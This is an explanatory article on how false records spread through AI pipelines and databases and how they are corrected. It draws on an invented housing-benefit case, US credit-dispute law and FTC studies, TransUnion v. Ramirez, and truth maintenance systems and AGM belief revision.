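# How errors spread through AI pipelines, and how they are contested and corrected

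## How an error travels from a source to an action

Error propagation in AI pipelines is the spread of a false statement or conclusion from the record where it first appears into other records and model outputs, and from there into decisions. An AI pipeline is the series of stages that turns raw data into a working model that people use. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) notes that lapses early in the pipeline often travel downstream in ways that are hard to reverse. The problem is older than AI, since offices copied one another's files long before models were trained on them. Correcting the source does not correct the copies, so someone has to find and change each one.

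### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. A court orders Anna Keller to pay a furniture shop €1,900. A clerk at the public register of court debts searches for her name, finds two people, and files the debt under the wrong one. This second Anna Keller ("Ms Keller" from here on) has no debts.

Every night the city's benefits office copies the register into its own database. A credit bureau buys the same data. When Ms Keller's housing benefit comes up for yearly review, a language model condenses her file into a half-page summary for the caseworker, which mentions an unpaid court debt. A scoring program then estimates the risk that her claim is false. With no debt on file she would score 0.34. The debt field in the database adds 0.10 and the mention in the summary adds another 0.18, so the program counts one false debt twice and scores her 0.62. The office puts payments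 on hold for anyone who scores above 0.50, so Ms Keller's next payment does not arrive.

As a graph, with each arrow meaning "derived from":

```
register entry          -->  court order
benefits database row   -->  register entry
credit bureau file      -->  register entry
AI summary              -->  benefits database row
risk score              -->  benefits database row, AI summary
stopped payment         -->  risk score
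```

The court order is true, but the register entry is a *source error*, a false or outdated statement in a record, document or dataset that later steps rely on. The database row, the bureau's file, the summary and the score are *derived records*, which people or systems produced from an earlier record and kept. The *cascade* of a source error is all the records and actions that depend on it, directly or through other records.

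The arrows are *provenance*, the recorded account of which inputs a record came from (many engineers say "lineage"). *PROV-DM*, a data model for such accounts from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. It treats derivations of one entity from another as a separate component, alongside activities and the responsible agents. An investigator can follow the arrows from the stopped payment to find where the trouble began, or follow them backwards from the register entry to find the cascade. But the benefits office may never have stored the arrows, in which case either search would require asking around.

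A wrong label on a machine can travel the same way. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) gives the example of a sensor in an air-conditioning unit that measures mixed air but is labeled "discharge air". Monitoring software could then read normal mixing as a failed heating coil and send a technician with the wrong diagnosis. If staff copy the unit's labels to other units of the same model, the mistake spreads across a portfolio of buildings.

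### Wrong inputs and wrong conclusions

Ms Keller's trouble began with a false input. An *inference error* is a false conclusion that a person, rule or model draws, whether or not the inputs were true. To *contest* a decision is to challenge it before someone with the duty and power to change it, and this takes different evidence for a false input than for an inference error.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalize the distinction in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, an outcome *Y* that nobody can observe yet. Let *x* be the true facts about her and *p(x)* the true probability of repayment given those facts. The bank has only recorded facts *x̃* and an estimated model *p̂*, and it lends when *p̂(x̃)* exceeds a cut-off *τ*. The decision can go wrong because the recorded facts differ from the true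 ones (one of their examples is public records of a different person with the same name), or because the model estimates the probability badly.

The bank's decision can also be wrong when all its facts and its probability estimate are right. Suppose that applicants with a high salary and little existing debt repay 95 times in 100, and that the bank lends when the probability of repayment is above 90%. It lends to 100 such applicants, and five default after losing a job or having an accident. The conclusion "she will repay" was false in those five cases even though every input was true. Any rule that decides on probabilities allows some errors of this sort, and whoever sets the threshold *τ* is choosing how many to accept.

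Language models are less systematic in how they draw false conclusions from true inputs. If Ms Keller's file correctly recorded that she had interpreted for a neighbour at a debt-advice session, a model might still summarise this as "attended debt advice". Once the office saves that summary, the false conclusion becomes a source error for whatever reads it next.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that someone contesting a decision based on a wrong input needs only to prove the true value and show that the same model would have decided differently with it. A badly estimated probability is harder to expose, so they propose training many equally good models and counting the disagreements. If 70 of 100 models would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her, a model picked at random from the set has at least about a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. When the recorded facts are true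 but too few, new evidence can overrule the decision, as when a student accused of cheating produces dated drafts of her work. These arguments assume that the decision maker wants to be right by its own standard, which may not be true of some offices.

They also distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which means accepting the decision as correct and advising the person how to change her circumstances. For Ms Keller, recourse would mean paying off a stranger's furniture debt.

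There is no general figure for how much of the error at the end of a pipeline comes from earlier stages. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) measures this for one pipeline, which sorts the comments in peer reviews and then judges the conflicts between reviewers and authors, or among reviewers. Flawed output from the early steps made the later steps worse, by 16.04 percentage points in one comparison. Yet entries with flawed early output accounted for only 15.73 percent of the erroneous words at the end of one path and 3.17 percent at the end of the other, so most of the errors would have remained even if the early steps had made none. The early steps were fairly accurate and had few errors to pass on. In a pipeline fed from an inaccurate register, more of the errors would come from earlier stages.

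### Models, retrieval and agents

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece by how probable it is after what came before. It learns its rules from examples rather than having them written by hand. People usually use a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Correcting an error may require changing any of these parts.

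A model learns from its *training data*. Developers collect examples from across the internet, filter them, and train the model on billions or trillions of them in a first stage called *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, some of them written by other models. A developer can delete a false page from the dataset in seconds, but this doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, and nobody repeats pre-training to remove the effect of one page.

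*Model weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine the strength of each connection in the network. No single weight holds the sentence about the €1,900. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports an interview with an engineer who explained the problem using a straight line drawn through a cloud of points. The line still predicts a person's value even if that person's point is removed after the line is drawn. Developers can also use *suppression*, which blocks the answer without changing the weights. The model then no longer gives the false statement, at least when asked in the expected way, but it retains what it learned.

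In *retrieval*, the system searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. This keeps the model current without new pre-training. It also makes some corrections easy, because the system can use a corrected document in its next answer, but earlier summaries and cached answers stay as they are. Retrieved text can also make a bad conclusion look well supported. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where cited passages lend authority to a claim they do not justify.

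An *AI agent* is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents as examples of what an agent may do. Many agents keep a *memory* of notes from earlier work to reread later, and each note is a derived record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, warns that a false sentence an agent writes in one step can become the input of the next, so that the error compounds. One architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent whose memory had become "infiltrated"; it responded strangely until staff cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Only three of their 16 interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, so this early report from the field doesn't show how common the problem is.

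These stores can overlap. *ENGRAM* (2026) presents a method for training an agent's experience into its weights. According to its ethics statement, removing records from retrieval does not erase what the weights encode, and the archived records also remain in storage.

### The steps of a complete correction

Suppose that Ms Keller finds out. A complete correction then takes seven steps, and each leaves something behind when it fails.

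| Step | What is left without it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | Everything stands, and new decisions keep using the entry |
| Someone with authority agrees | Ms Keller holds proof, and the register still shows the debt |
| The register changes the source | The benefits office may make an exception for her, but the next nightly copy brings the debt back |
| Each holder of a derived record hears of the change | The register is right; the benefits office and the credit bureau work from old copies |
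| Each holder repairs its records | The office knows that the debt is false, and its old summary still feeds the score |
| The office reverses the action | Every record is right, and the payment is still on hold |
| Ms Keller receives redress | Payments resume, and she keeps the late fees on her rent |

The legal term for the third step is *rectification* when it concerns inaccurate personal data and the person the data describes has asked for it. *Detection* means noticing that a derived record rests on something that has since changed or gone, and each holder has to do this. *Repair* means replacing that derived record with a correct one or removing it. The invented score shows why a partial repair can achieve nothing. If the office clears the debt from its database but keeps the summary, Ms Keller's score drops from 0.62 to 0.52, which is still above the cut-off.

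Some actions cannot be reversed. The office cannot undo a missed rent payment, so it has to take a *compensating action*, a new act that offsets the old one, such as a back payment. *Redress* is broader and covers making good the harm by refund, reinstatement, compensation or apology. The order of the steps can change, and a decent office would pay her before fixing the files. But if nobody fixes the files, the next review will stop the payment again.

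The middle of the list looks the most fragile because it depends on people who did not make the mistake and may not know they hold a copy of it. Akhtar and Freeman describe a reviewer who overrules an agent, but the correction stays in an email or a ticket that never reaches the agent, so the agent repeats the mistake. The practitioners Gopinath and colleagues interviewed said that teams own single sources, models or checks, but no role owns the chain between them, so a defect can cross several stages that each look correct before it surfaces. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), harm also tends to appear in a different layer from the one where the control belongs. Ms Keller will complain to the benefits office because her money stopped there, but the clerk who can fix the entry works at the register.

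*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that when companies build on one another's models, downstream developers also struggle to recognise biases from upstream components without targeted disclosure.

Stored provenance would help, and computing has had formal ways of tracking dependencies since the 1970s. In *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science*, Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues (2025) propose a shared ledger for research data that treats every copy of a dataset as a separate item, because copies can change independently. When a curator marks one item invalid, the system can flag everything that came from it. Marchioro and colleagues have not published performance measurements yet, and flagging an item does not correct it. A forecasting model trained on a withdrawn dataset makes the same forecasts after it is flagged. European data-protection law requires many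 data holders to tell recipients about a correction.

### Reach and delay

Some arithmetic, again with illustrative numbers, shows how fast a correction thins out. One source feeds 4 databases, and each database feeds 5 decisions, 20 in all. Suppose that the source passes the correction to each database with probability 0.8, and that a database which has received it passes it to each of its decisions with probability 0.8. The correction then reaches, on average,

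20 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 decisions.

Of the 7.2 decisions that the correction misses, 4 sit below databases that never received it and 3.2 below databases that received it but did not pass it on. With *n* decisions, *k* steps and probability *q* at each step, the correction reaches an average of *n* × *q*^*k* decisions, so a chain of five steps at 0.8 would reach about 6.6 of 20. To reach an average of 19 of 20 over two steps, each step has to work more than 97 percent of the time. If the links succeed or fail independently, the chance that the correction reaches all 20 decisions is 0.8^24, or roughly one in 200.

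Failures probably cluster, because a database that misses the notice leaves all five of its decisions uncorrected. Clustering doesn't change the average as long as each step's probability stays at 0.8, but it means that some people get a full correction and others get none.

Offices keep making decisions until a correction arrives, so a longer delay means more decisions that rest on the error. The number of these decisions is the number made per day multiplied by the days of delay. At 10 decisions a day, a 30-day delay produces 300. If the correction then reaches only 64 percent of the stream, 3.6 decisions a day still use the old record, and by day 90 the total is 300 + 216 = 516. All of these decisions are exposed to the error, but some would have come out the same without it. Ms Keller's would have been different, because her payment goes through at 0.34.

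## Credit files and the right to dispute them, from 1970

In October 1970 the United States Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave people a legal way to challenge the files that credit bureaus kept on them. A credit bureau collects records of people's loans, debts and payments and sells reports on them to lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold most of the data. More than 30,000 *furnishers*, the firms that supply the data, sent about 4 billion updates a month, according to the *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006) by the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency.

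A bureau has to work out which person each record belongs to, and often it cannot be certain. Social Security numbers, which serve as national identifiers, may be missing or mistyped. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains that bureaus therefore accept a record without a matching number if enough other details match. Court records are even harder to match, since by one estimate only 3 percent include the number. Ms Keller's trouble with her namesake would be a common problem in credit reporting.

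Under the original Act, only the bureau had a duty to correct errors, and it had to look into a dispute "within a reasonable period of time". That wording still appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. Congress added a 30-day limit and duties for furnishers in 1996, and in 2003 it required the investigation itself to be reasonable.

### A dispute, step by step

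Suppose Ms Keller lives in Ohio. A debt collector reports the other Anna Keller's furniture debt to all three credit bureaus, each bureau adds it to Ms Keller's file, and a credit card company turns her down.

Section 615(a) of the Act (§ 1681m in the U.S. Code) applies to anyone who refuses a person something even partly because of a credit report. The card company must therefore give Ms Keller the score it used, the bureau's name and telephone number, and notice of her rights to a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute its contents. It must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The law leaves Ms Keller to find any error herself, usually after it has already harmed her.

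When a consumer disputes an entry in her credit file, section 611(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (15 U.S.C. § 1681i) requires the bureau to investigate free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends further evidence during that time. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must pass it, with all the relevant information she has supplied, to the company that furnished the entry, such as a debt collector. Section 623(b) (15 U.S.C. § 1681s–2) requires that company to investigate, review what the bureau sent, and report back before the bureau's deadline.

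If the debt turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must promptly delete or correct it. This helps Ms Keller if the collector never answers, because the bureau must then delete the entry. The bureau then has five business days to send her the result in writing with a revised report. If the debt stays, she may add her side to the file in a statement, which the bureau can limit to 100 words.

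The collector is responsible for getting the copies at the other two bureaus corrected. Section 623(b)(1)(D) requires it to report its finding to every other nationwide bureau it supplied, and section 611(a)(5)(D) requires the nationwide bureaus to run an automated system for sending such corrections. This rule does not cover bureaus that operate in only one region.

A deleted debt could also come back with the collector's next monthly file, much as the nightly copy would restore it at the benefits office. Section 611(a)(5)(B) forbids the bureau to reinsert the debt unless the collector certifies that the information is complete and accurate. If the bureau does reinsert it, it must tell Ms Keller within five business days.

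The weakest provision concerns those who have already received the report. Under section 611(d), the bureau notifies them only if Ms Keller asks and names them, whereas European law requires the data holder to notify them. She can name only those who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. Section 611 does not require the card company to reconsider her application after the bureau notifies it.

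Ms Keller could also write directly to the collector. If the rules cover her dispute and the collector finds that its report was inaccurate, section 623(a)(8) requires it to notify every bureau it sent the information to, which is a wider correction than the one above. But section 623(c) bars private lawsuits over that duty and leaves enforcement to federal and state officials. She can sue the collector over a careless investigation only if a bureau forwarded her dispute, so she would do well to write to both the bureau and the collector.

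### What a dispute code leaves out

For years the collector would probably never have seen Ms Keller's letter. A bureau employee would have read it and filled in a form on e-OSCAR, the industry's electronic dispute system, choosing one or two of 26 codes, such as "Not his/hers". The form also included identifying details from the bureau's file and, if the employee thought it necessary, some free text. By December 2004 more than 83 percent of disputes went through e-OSCAR, according to the FTC and Federal Reserve Board. The bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), showed the two agencies the full list of codes but refused to let them publish it, arguing that credit-repair companies would use it to get accurate debts removed.

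Suppose Ms Keller encloses a letter from the furniture shop giving the buyer's date of birth and former address, which both differ from hers. The furnisher receives a code for her conclusion without the evidence for it. Some furnishers also disliked this system. Members of one industry coalition said that 30 to 40 percent of disputes reached them under a catch-all code such as "other", which made the investigations slow and costly. Most furnishers, though, found the information sufficient. TransUnion said that most disputes arrived without documents, and that it corrected a file itself when it could authenticate the papers a person sent.

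These habits were still in place in 2012, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, examined the system. CFPB (2012) reported that the bureaus referred 85 percent of disputed items to furnishers and settled the rest themselves. Only 26 percent of the electronic disputes included any explanatory text, and the bureaus generally did not forward documents, according to agency findings that Sovern quotes.

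The furnisher's response to the code matters as much. Several furnishers told the FTC and the Federal Reserve that they compared the dispute notice with their own records. This comparison is a fair test of whether the bureau copied the record correctly, but it cannot show that the record itself is wrong. A collector that holds only a name and a city will find that both match Ms Keller and mark the debt "Verified as Reported".

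According to CDIA, in the first five months of 2004 furnishers responded to e-OSCAR disputes by having the data modified in 53.64 percent of cases, confirming it in 22.37 percent and having it deleted in 17.74 percent. The bureaus deleted the data in the remaining 6.27 percent because furnishers didn't answer in time. These figures may overstate how often consumers succeeded because, as CDIA itself pointed out, a modification may be an ordinary update. For example, a collector who updates the balance but leaves the debt on Ms Keller's file has modified the data.

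Of the disputes that the three bureaus sent through e-OSCAR in April 2004, furnishers answered 54 percent within a week. Consumer groups agreed that reinvestigations usually finished quickly, but objected that they involved little investigation.

In April 2006 CDIA called the idea of sending consumers' documents through e-OSCAR "questionable", but the industry began doing so after the FTC published its accuracy study in 2013. The new version of e-OSCAR passes the documents to the lender and requires the lender to look at them. By the end of 2013, people could also upload documents online.

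### How many files the FTC found wrong

The FTC's accuracy study used disputes from 2011, so its results describe the older system. It was the first national study to involve consumers, furnishers, bureaus and Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score. The researchers drew on a list of 174,680 people from the three bureaus. People with low scores were less likely to accept an invitation and more likely to have serious errors, so the researchers invited more of them and paid them $75 instead of $25. The final 1,001 participants resembled the country's credit users in score, age and region.

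A research associate went through all three credit reports with each participant by telephone. If a participant spotted a possible error that could affect a FICO score, the associate drafted a dispute letter for the participant to sign and post. The letter gave the bureau no sign that it came from a study. After at least eight weeks, the researchers obtained the disputed reports again, and Fair Isaac recalculated the scores.

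| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after the dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The score rose for 120 people and fell for 9, and for more than half of these 129 people the largest change was under 20 points. CDIA stresses that "just" five percent of people had errors that could make them pay more for a loan. The share is only 2.2 percent when counted by report, because someone with such an error in one report usually has two reports without one. But lenders often combine all three reports. The bureaus also held files on roughly 200 million people, so five percent would be about 10 million.

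The study treated an error as confirmed whenever the bureau changed the report. This can overcount errors, since a bureau also deletes true debts that a furnisher fails to verify in time. It can also undercount them, since 56 of the 262 people who disputed something got no changes and 109 got only some of the changes they asked for, and the researchers could not tell who was right about the items left unchanged. Participants also had trained help finding errors and drafting letters, which most people don't have.

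A year later the researchers interviewed 121 of the 179 people who still had a disputed item on file. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, but half of them planned to give up, most often because the item no longer seemed important or they had lost interest. Forty-nine of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the outcome, and of the 56 who remembered a notice, about half said it gave no reason. The FTC concedes that some of these people may have misremembered, but people who never hear that their dispute failed are unlikely to pursue it.

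Reinsertion, the return of a deleted item, appeared to be rare. The FTC researchers pulled new reports for 202 people whose files the bureaus had changed and found that an item had come back for two of them, or about 1 percent. In one case, a bureau had removed a $487 collection debt, which would have raised the man's score from 576 to 607, but the debt reappeared at $817 and cancelled the gain. He said that nobody had told him and that fighting it again would be a waste of time. In an earlier government survey, 13 percent of people who had won a deletion believed that the item had returned. The FTC's figure is better evidence because it is based on actual reports, though two cases are too few for a precise rate.

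Newer figures are less reliable. A 2021 Consumer Reports survey found that 11 percent of respondents had errors in their account information, but the CFPB notes that the sample was not nationally representative and thinks the true share is probably higher. The FTC study tracked only files and scores. It did not check whether lenders who had priced a loan on the old score learned of the change, so how often a correction reaches past decisions is still unknown.

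### Living people on the death file

A false death record reaches more organizations than a false debt. The Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, keeps a Death Master File that other agencies, banks and credit bureaus use to find out who has died. A 2012 news report estimated that about 1,000 living people are added to it by accident each month. The report's estimate of 500,000 people affected in all is probably too high, because reaching that total at the monthly rate would take more than 40 years of uncorrected mistakes. Some false entries may be deliberate. In June 2026 the Washington Post reported a whistleblower's claim that Trump administration officials had planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead.

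One entry can leave the person with several separate jobs:

| Who holds a copy | What can happen | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | Her benefits stop | Prove her identity and get a letter confirming the mistake |
| Her bank | It freezes her accounts | Show the letter and ask for access |
| Each credit bureau | It reports her as "deceased" | Dispute the entry with that bureau |
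| A lender that marked her account "deceased" | It sends the mark to the bureaus again | Get the lender to correct its own records |
| A landlord or employer who saw the report | The refusal stands | Have the bureau notify them, then apply again |

Only the first job corrects the source. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps with the bureaus and the lender, but it offers no procedure for unfreezing a bank account or restarting a pension. The order also matters, because if she clears the bureaus before the lender has fixed its records, the lender may report her dead again in its next data file.

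### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

Ideally someone would correct a false entry before anybody reads it. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder to sue over errors that nobody has read yet.

TransUnion sold lenders an extra check that compared an applicant's first and last name with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. It did not compare birth dates or any other details. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his report carried a warning that he might be on the list, and his wife bought the car instead. This was an inference error, because the list and Ramirez's name were both correct and only the match was false.

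Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of warning on file. During the seven months in question, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. Federal courts require a concrete harm before they will award damages, and the Court held by five votes to four that only these 1,853 people had suffered one from TransUnion's failure to use reasonable procedures. The false warnings about the other 6,332 people had stayed in TransUnion's own files. The majority compared them to a defamatory letter kept in the writer's desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send the warnings out later was not enough for damages, although the majority accepted that a sufficiently imminent risk could justify a court order to prevent the harm.

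Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the warnings in just seven months, which he saw as a serious risk for the other people with warnings in their files. He also argued that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable care over their own file. His argument fits how credit files work, because a bureau keeps them to sell, unlike a letter left in a drawer. The ruling leaves the bureaus' duties unchanged, and state courts may still hear some of these claims. But a person whose false entry has not yet reached anyone now depends more on public enforcement.

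### Complaints and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Much of that enforcement falls to the CFPB, which also takes complaints from the public. It began accepting complaints about credit reporting in October 2012 and had recorded just over 10,000 about a year later, according to Public Interest Network's *Big Credit Bureaus, Big Mistakes* (2013). American Banker's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* reports that the bureau received 1.6 million complaints about all financial products in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88 percent, concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

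A separate report to Congress, CFPB (2025), covers people who appear to have disputed an entry with a bureau before they complained. When such a complaint brings relief, it is mostly non-monetary, such as a change to the credit report, which does not compensate people for loans they lost.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Experian on January 7, 2025, alleging that it failed to reinvestigate disputes properly and delete unverified information, according to Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*. The agency has since been pulling back. In August it proposed raising the threshold for supervising consumer reporting firms from $7 million in annual receipts, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Its latest staffing proposal would cut the team that handles complaints by 40 percent from its level at the start of 2025, WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB*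 (2026) reports. It also plans to stop publishing what people write in their complaints.

CFPB (2026) blames the surge on misuse by "credit repair and other actors", meaning mainly companies that charge people to remove bad entries from their files. The bureaus have argued this for years, and the Act gives such companies a reason to file in bulk. If a furnisher cannot answer a dispute within 30 days, the entry comes off the file even if the debt is real, so bulk filing may remove true debts along with false ones. It would also delay people with honest disputes.

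Oliver Wyman's *CFPB online complaint portal* (2021), which Experian hosts, reports that 84 percent of submissions in 2020 came from people or firms who had written to the CFPB about more than one bureau on the same day, up from 57 percent in 2017. More submissions also used similar language. Oliver Wyman considers this consistent with the work of credit-repair companies or non-profit organisations.

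These patterns are weak evidence that the disputes are unfounded. Furnishers often send the same data to all three bureaus, so Ms Keller would have good reason to complain about all three on one day. Shared wording is also weak evidence, because the FTC publishes a sample dispute letter on its website. Its researchers used a similar form for the 262 disputants in the accuracy study, and the bureaus changed something for 79 percent of them. But some honest disputes are mistaken, like those of the 37 people who later accepted the bureau's version. Checking a random sample of the 2025 complaints against documents would give better evidence than either side's inferences from the number of complaints.

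Consumer advocates object to a related proposal that people go to the bureaus before they complain to the CFPB. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told Americans for Financial Reform that nothing in the law that created the agency requires this and that the proposal looked like "an effort to stifle complaints".

Language models have made it harder to sort complaints. The bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and people now draft complaints with ChatGPT, according to Goodwin's account of the CFPB's report. This filter could reject Ms Keller's complaint for using a template and accept those from a credit-repair company whose chatbot rewords every letter. The Act's own ground for dismissing a dispute as frivolous is more useful here because it depends on whether the person has supplied enough information to investigate.

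## Tracking what depends on what, from 1979

A credit bureau that deletes a false debt usually has no list of the decisions that relied on it. AI researchers in the 1970s had a smaller version of this problem inside single programs. A program would make an assumption and draw conclusions from it. When the assumption turned out to be false, as it often did, the program had to work out which conclusions to drop. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) proposed recording the reasons for every conclusion, so that a program could update its beliefs step by step when it gave up a hypothesis. A *truth maintenance system* is the component that keeps these reasons and uses them to determine the program's current beliefs.

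Tracking dependencies was meant to save work. In a toy puzzle from de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), three variables can each be 0 or 1, and every choice triggers a long calculation. A program that tries all eight combinations from scratch does 24 calculations. One that backs up to its latest choice after each contradiction does 14, and it could avoid eight of those by recording what each result depended on. An office needs the same kind of record to correct an error.

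### Nodes, justifications and labels

Doyle's 1979 system, as de Kleer summarises it, gives every statement a *node*, labelled IN if the program believes the statement and OUT if it doesn't. OUT means only that the program has no valid reason to believe the statement, not that it believes the statement is false.

A node is IN when it has at least one valid *justification*. Each justification has an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. The out-list expresses "unless". Suppose that the benefits office in Ms Keller's case had run on such a system:

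| Node | Justification | At first | After the shop's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: the register lists a debt under Ms Keller | Taken as given | IN | IN |
| M: the entry belongs to another Anna Keller | None at first | OUT | IN |
| D: Ms Keller has a court debt | R is IN and M is OUT | IN | OUT |
| H: hold her payment | D is IN | IN | OUT |
| T: her tenancy agreement is missing | Taken as given | IN | IN |
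| L: ask her for documents | D is IN, or T is IN | IN | IN |

A letter from the furniture shop shows that the buyer was someone else, and a clerk gives M a justification. D was IN only while M was OUT, so D goes OUT, and H, which depends on D, goes OUT too. L loses one of its two justifications, but the other is still valid, so L stays IN. The office lifts the hold but still writes to Ms Keller, because her tenancy agreement is missing. R doesn't change either, because the register still lists the debt.

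The system has deleted nothing, so if the letter turns out to be a forgery, M goes OUT again and the system restores D and H without deriving them a second time. But if the program stopped halfway through drawing conclusions from D, relabelling restores only the conclusions it had reached. The program then has to find the missing ones or start again and repeat some of its work.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Suppose the benefits office records the debt because the credit bureau lists it, and the bureau lists it because the benefits office records it. Each record's justification then looks valid on its own. The system requires a chain of reasons that begins outside the circle, so both records go OUT once the register entry does.

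A contradiction can also start the relabelling. Suppose the office receives a court certificate that Ms Keller has no debts, and a rule marks the certificate and D as incompatible. The system traces the contradiction back to its assumptions, which Doyle defined as nodes that are IN partly because something else is OUT. These include D. The system picks one assumption to reject and gives a justification to a node on that assumption's out-list. Here M becomes IN, and the hold is lifted. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking. The diagnosis depends on which exceptions are listed. If Ms Keller had owed the money and paid it, this system would still have concluded that the entry belonged to someone else, because it has no other exception to choose.

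Some sets of justifications have no stable labelling. For example, if a node's only justification is that the node itself is OUT, it would have to be IN whenever it is OUT. Such loops can make the algorithm run forever, and de Kleer notes that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

### Labels that list assumptions

De Kleer objected that Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. He worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works. Finding the broken component means comparing predictions that contradict one another, which is harder in a system that removes every contradiction as soon as it appears.

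His assumption-based version replaces IN and OUT with a label listing the sets of assumptions under which a statement holds. Suppose *a* is the assumption that the register entry is about Ms Keller, and *t* is the assumption that her tenancy agreement is missing. The label for "hold her payment" lists only {*a*}, while the label for "ask her for documents" lists {*a*} and {*t*}, either of which is enough. The labels show which statements would still hold without *a*, so no statement has to be changed from IN to OUT to find out.

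The system works out these labels from the justifications. In one of de Kleer's examples, the letters A to E are assumptions:

```
x + y = 1    holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}
x = 1        holds under {A, C} or {D, E}
```

The two equations imply that *y* = 0. To label this conclusion, the system merges one set from each line in every possible combination, which gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. It drops {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough, and {A, B, D, E} because it has found that A, B and E contradict one another and keeps a list of such combinations. The label of *y* = 0 therefore contains two sets, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. If A turns out to be false, the conclusion still follows from the second set.

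A contradiction also does less damage here. When two statements conflict, the program drops only the conclusions that depend on both, and it can keep working with each statement separately.

The drawback is that *n* assumptions can form up to 2^*n* sets to consider, which is 1,024 for ten assumptions and a 302-digit number for a thousand. De Kleer argues that the method stays practical even with a thousand assumptions, because most contradictions involve only a few of them and each contradiction rules out every larger set that contains those few. He found it hard to construct a problem that forces the system through every combination unless setting up the problem took a comparable amount of work. But he also says that the method doesn't suit every task, since a program that needs only one solution does extra work when it uses a method designed to find all of them.

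Deleting a justification means recomputing the label of everything that followed from it. If the justification had helped to prove a contradiction, the system also has to reopen combinations that it had ruled out, which can affect every label it holds. De Kleer calls direct removal a bad idea. He recommends attaching an extra assumption in advance to every justification that someone might want to withdraw, and then contradicting that assumption to withdraw it. The system's builder therefore has to decide beforehand which inferences might be wrong.

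### Giving up as little as possible

When premises jointly lead to a false conclusion, a reasoner also has to choose which premise to give up. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational reasoner changes its beliefs, which philosophers call AGM after their initials. It describes an ideal reasoner whose set of beliefs *K* already contains everything that follows logically from it. There are three operations:

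- *Expansion*, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and all its consequences.
- *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, gives up *p*.
- *Revision*, *K* * *p*, adds *p* and keeps the result consistent.

Revision combines the other two, since the reasoner first gives up the denial of *p* and then adds *p*:

*K* * *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

The guiding idea is *minimal change*, or giving up no more than necessary. To contract *K* by *p*, the reasoner finds all the largest possible parts of *K* that don't imply *p*, selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected parts have in common.

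Suppose the office believes that the register lists a debt under Ms Keller and that every debt listed under her is hers. It follows that she has a debt. To give up this conclusion, the office must give up at least one of the two premises, and logic alone doesn't settle which. A sensible clerk would keep the first, because anyone can look up what the register lists, and drop the belief that every debt listed under her is hers. AGM leaves this choice to a ranking of beliefs that the reasoner supplies.

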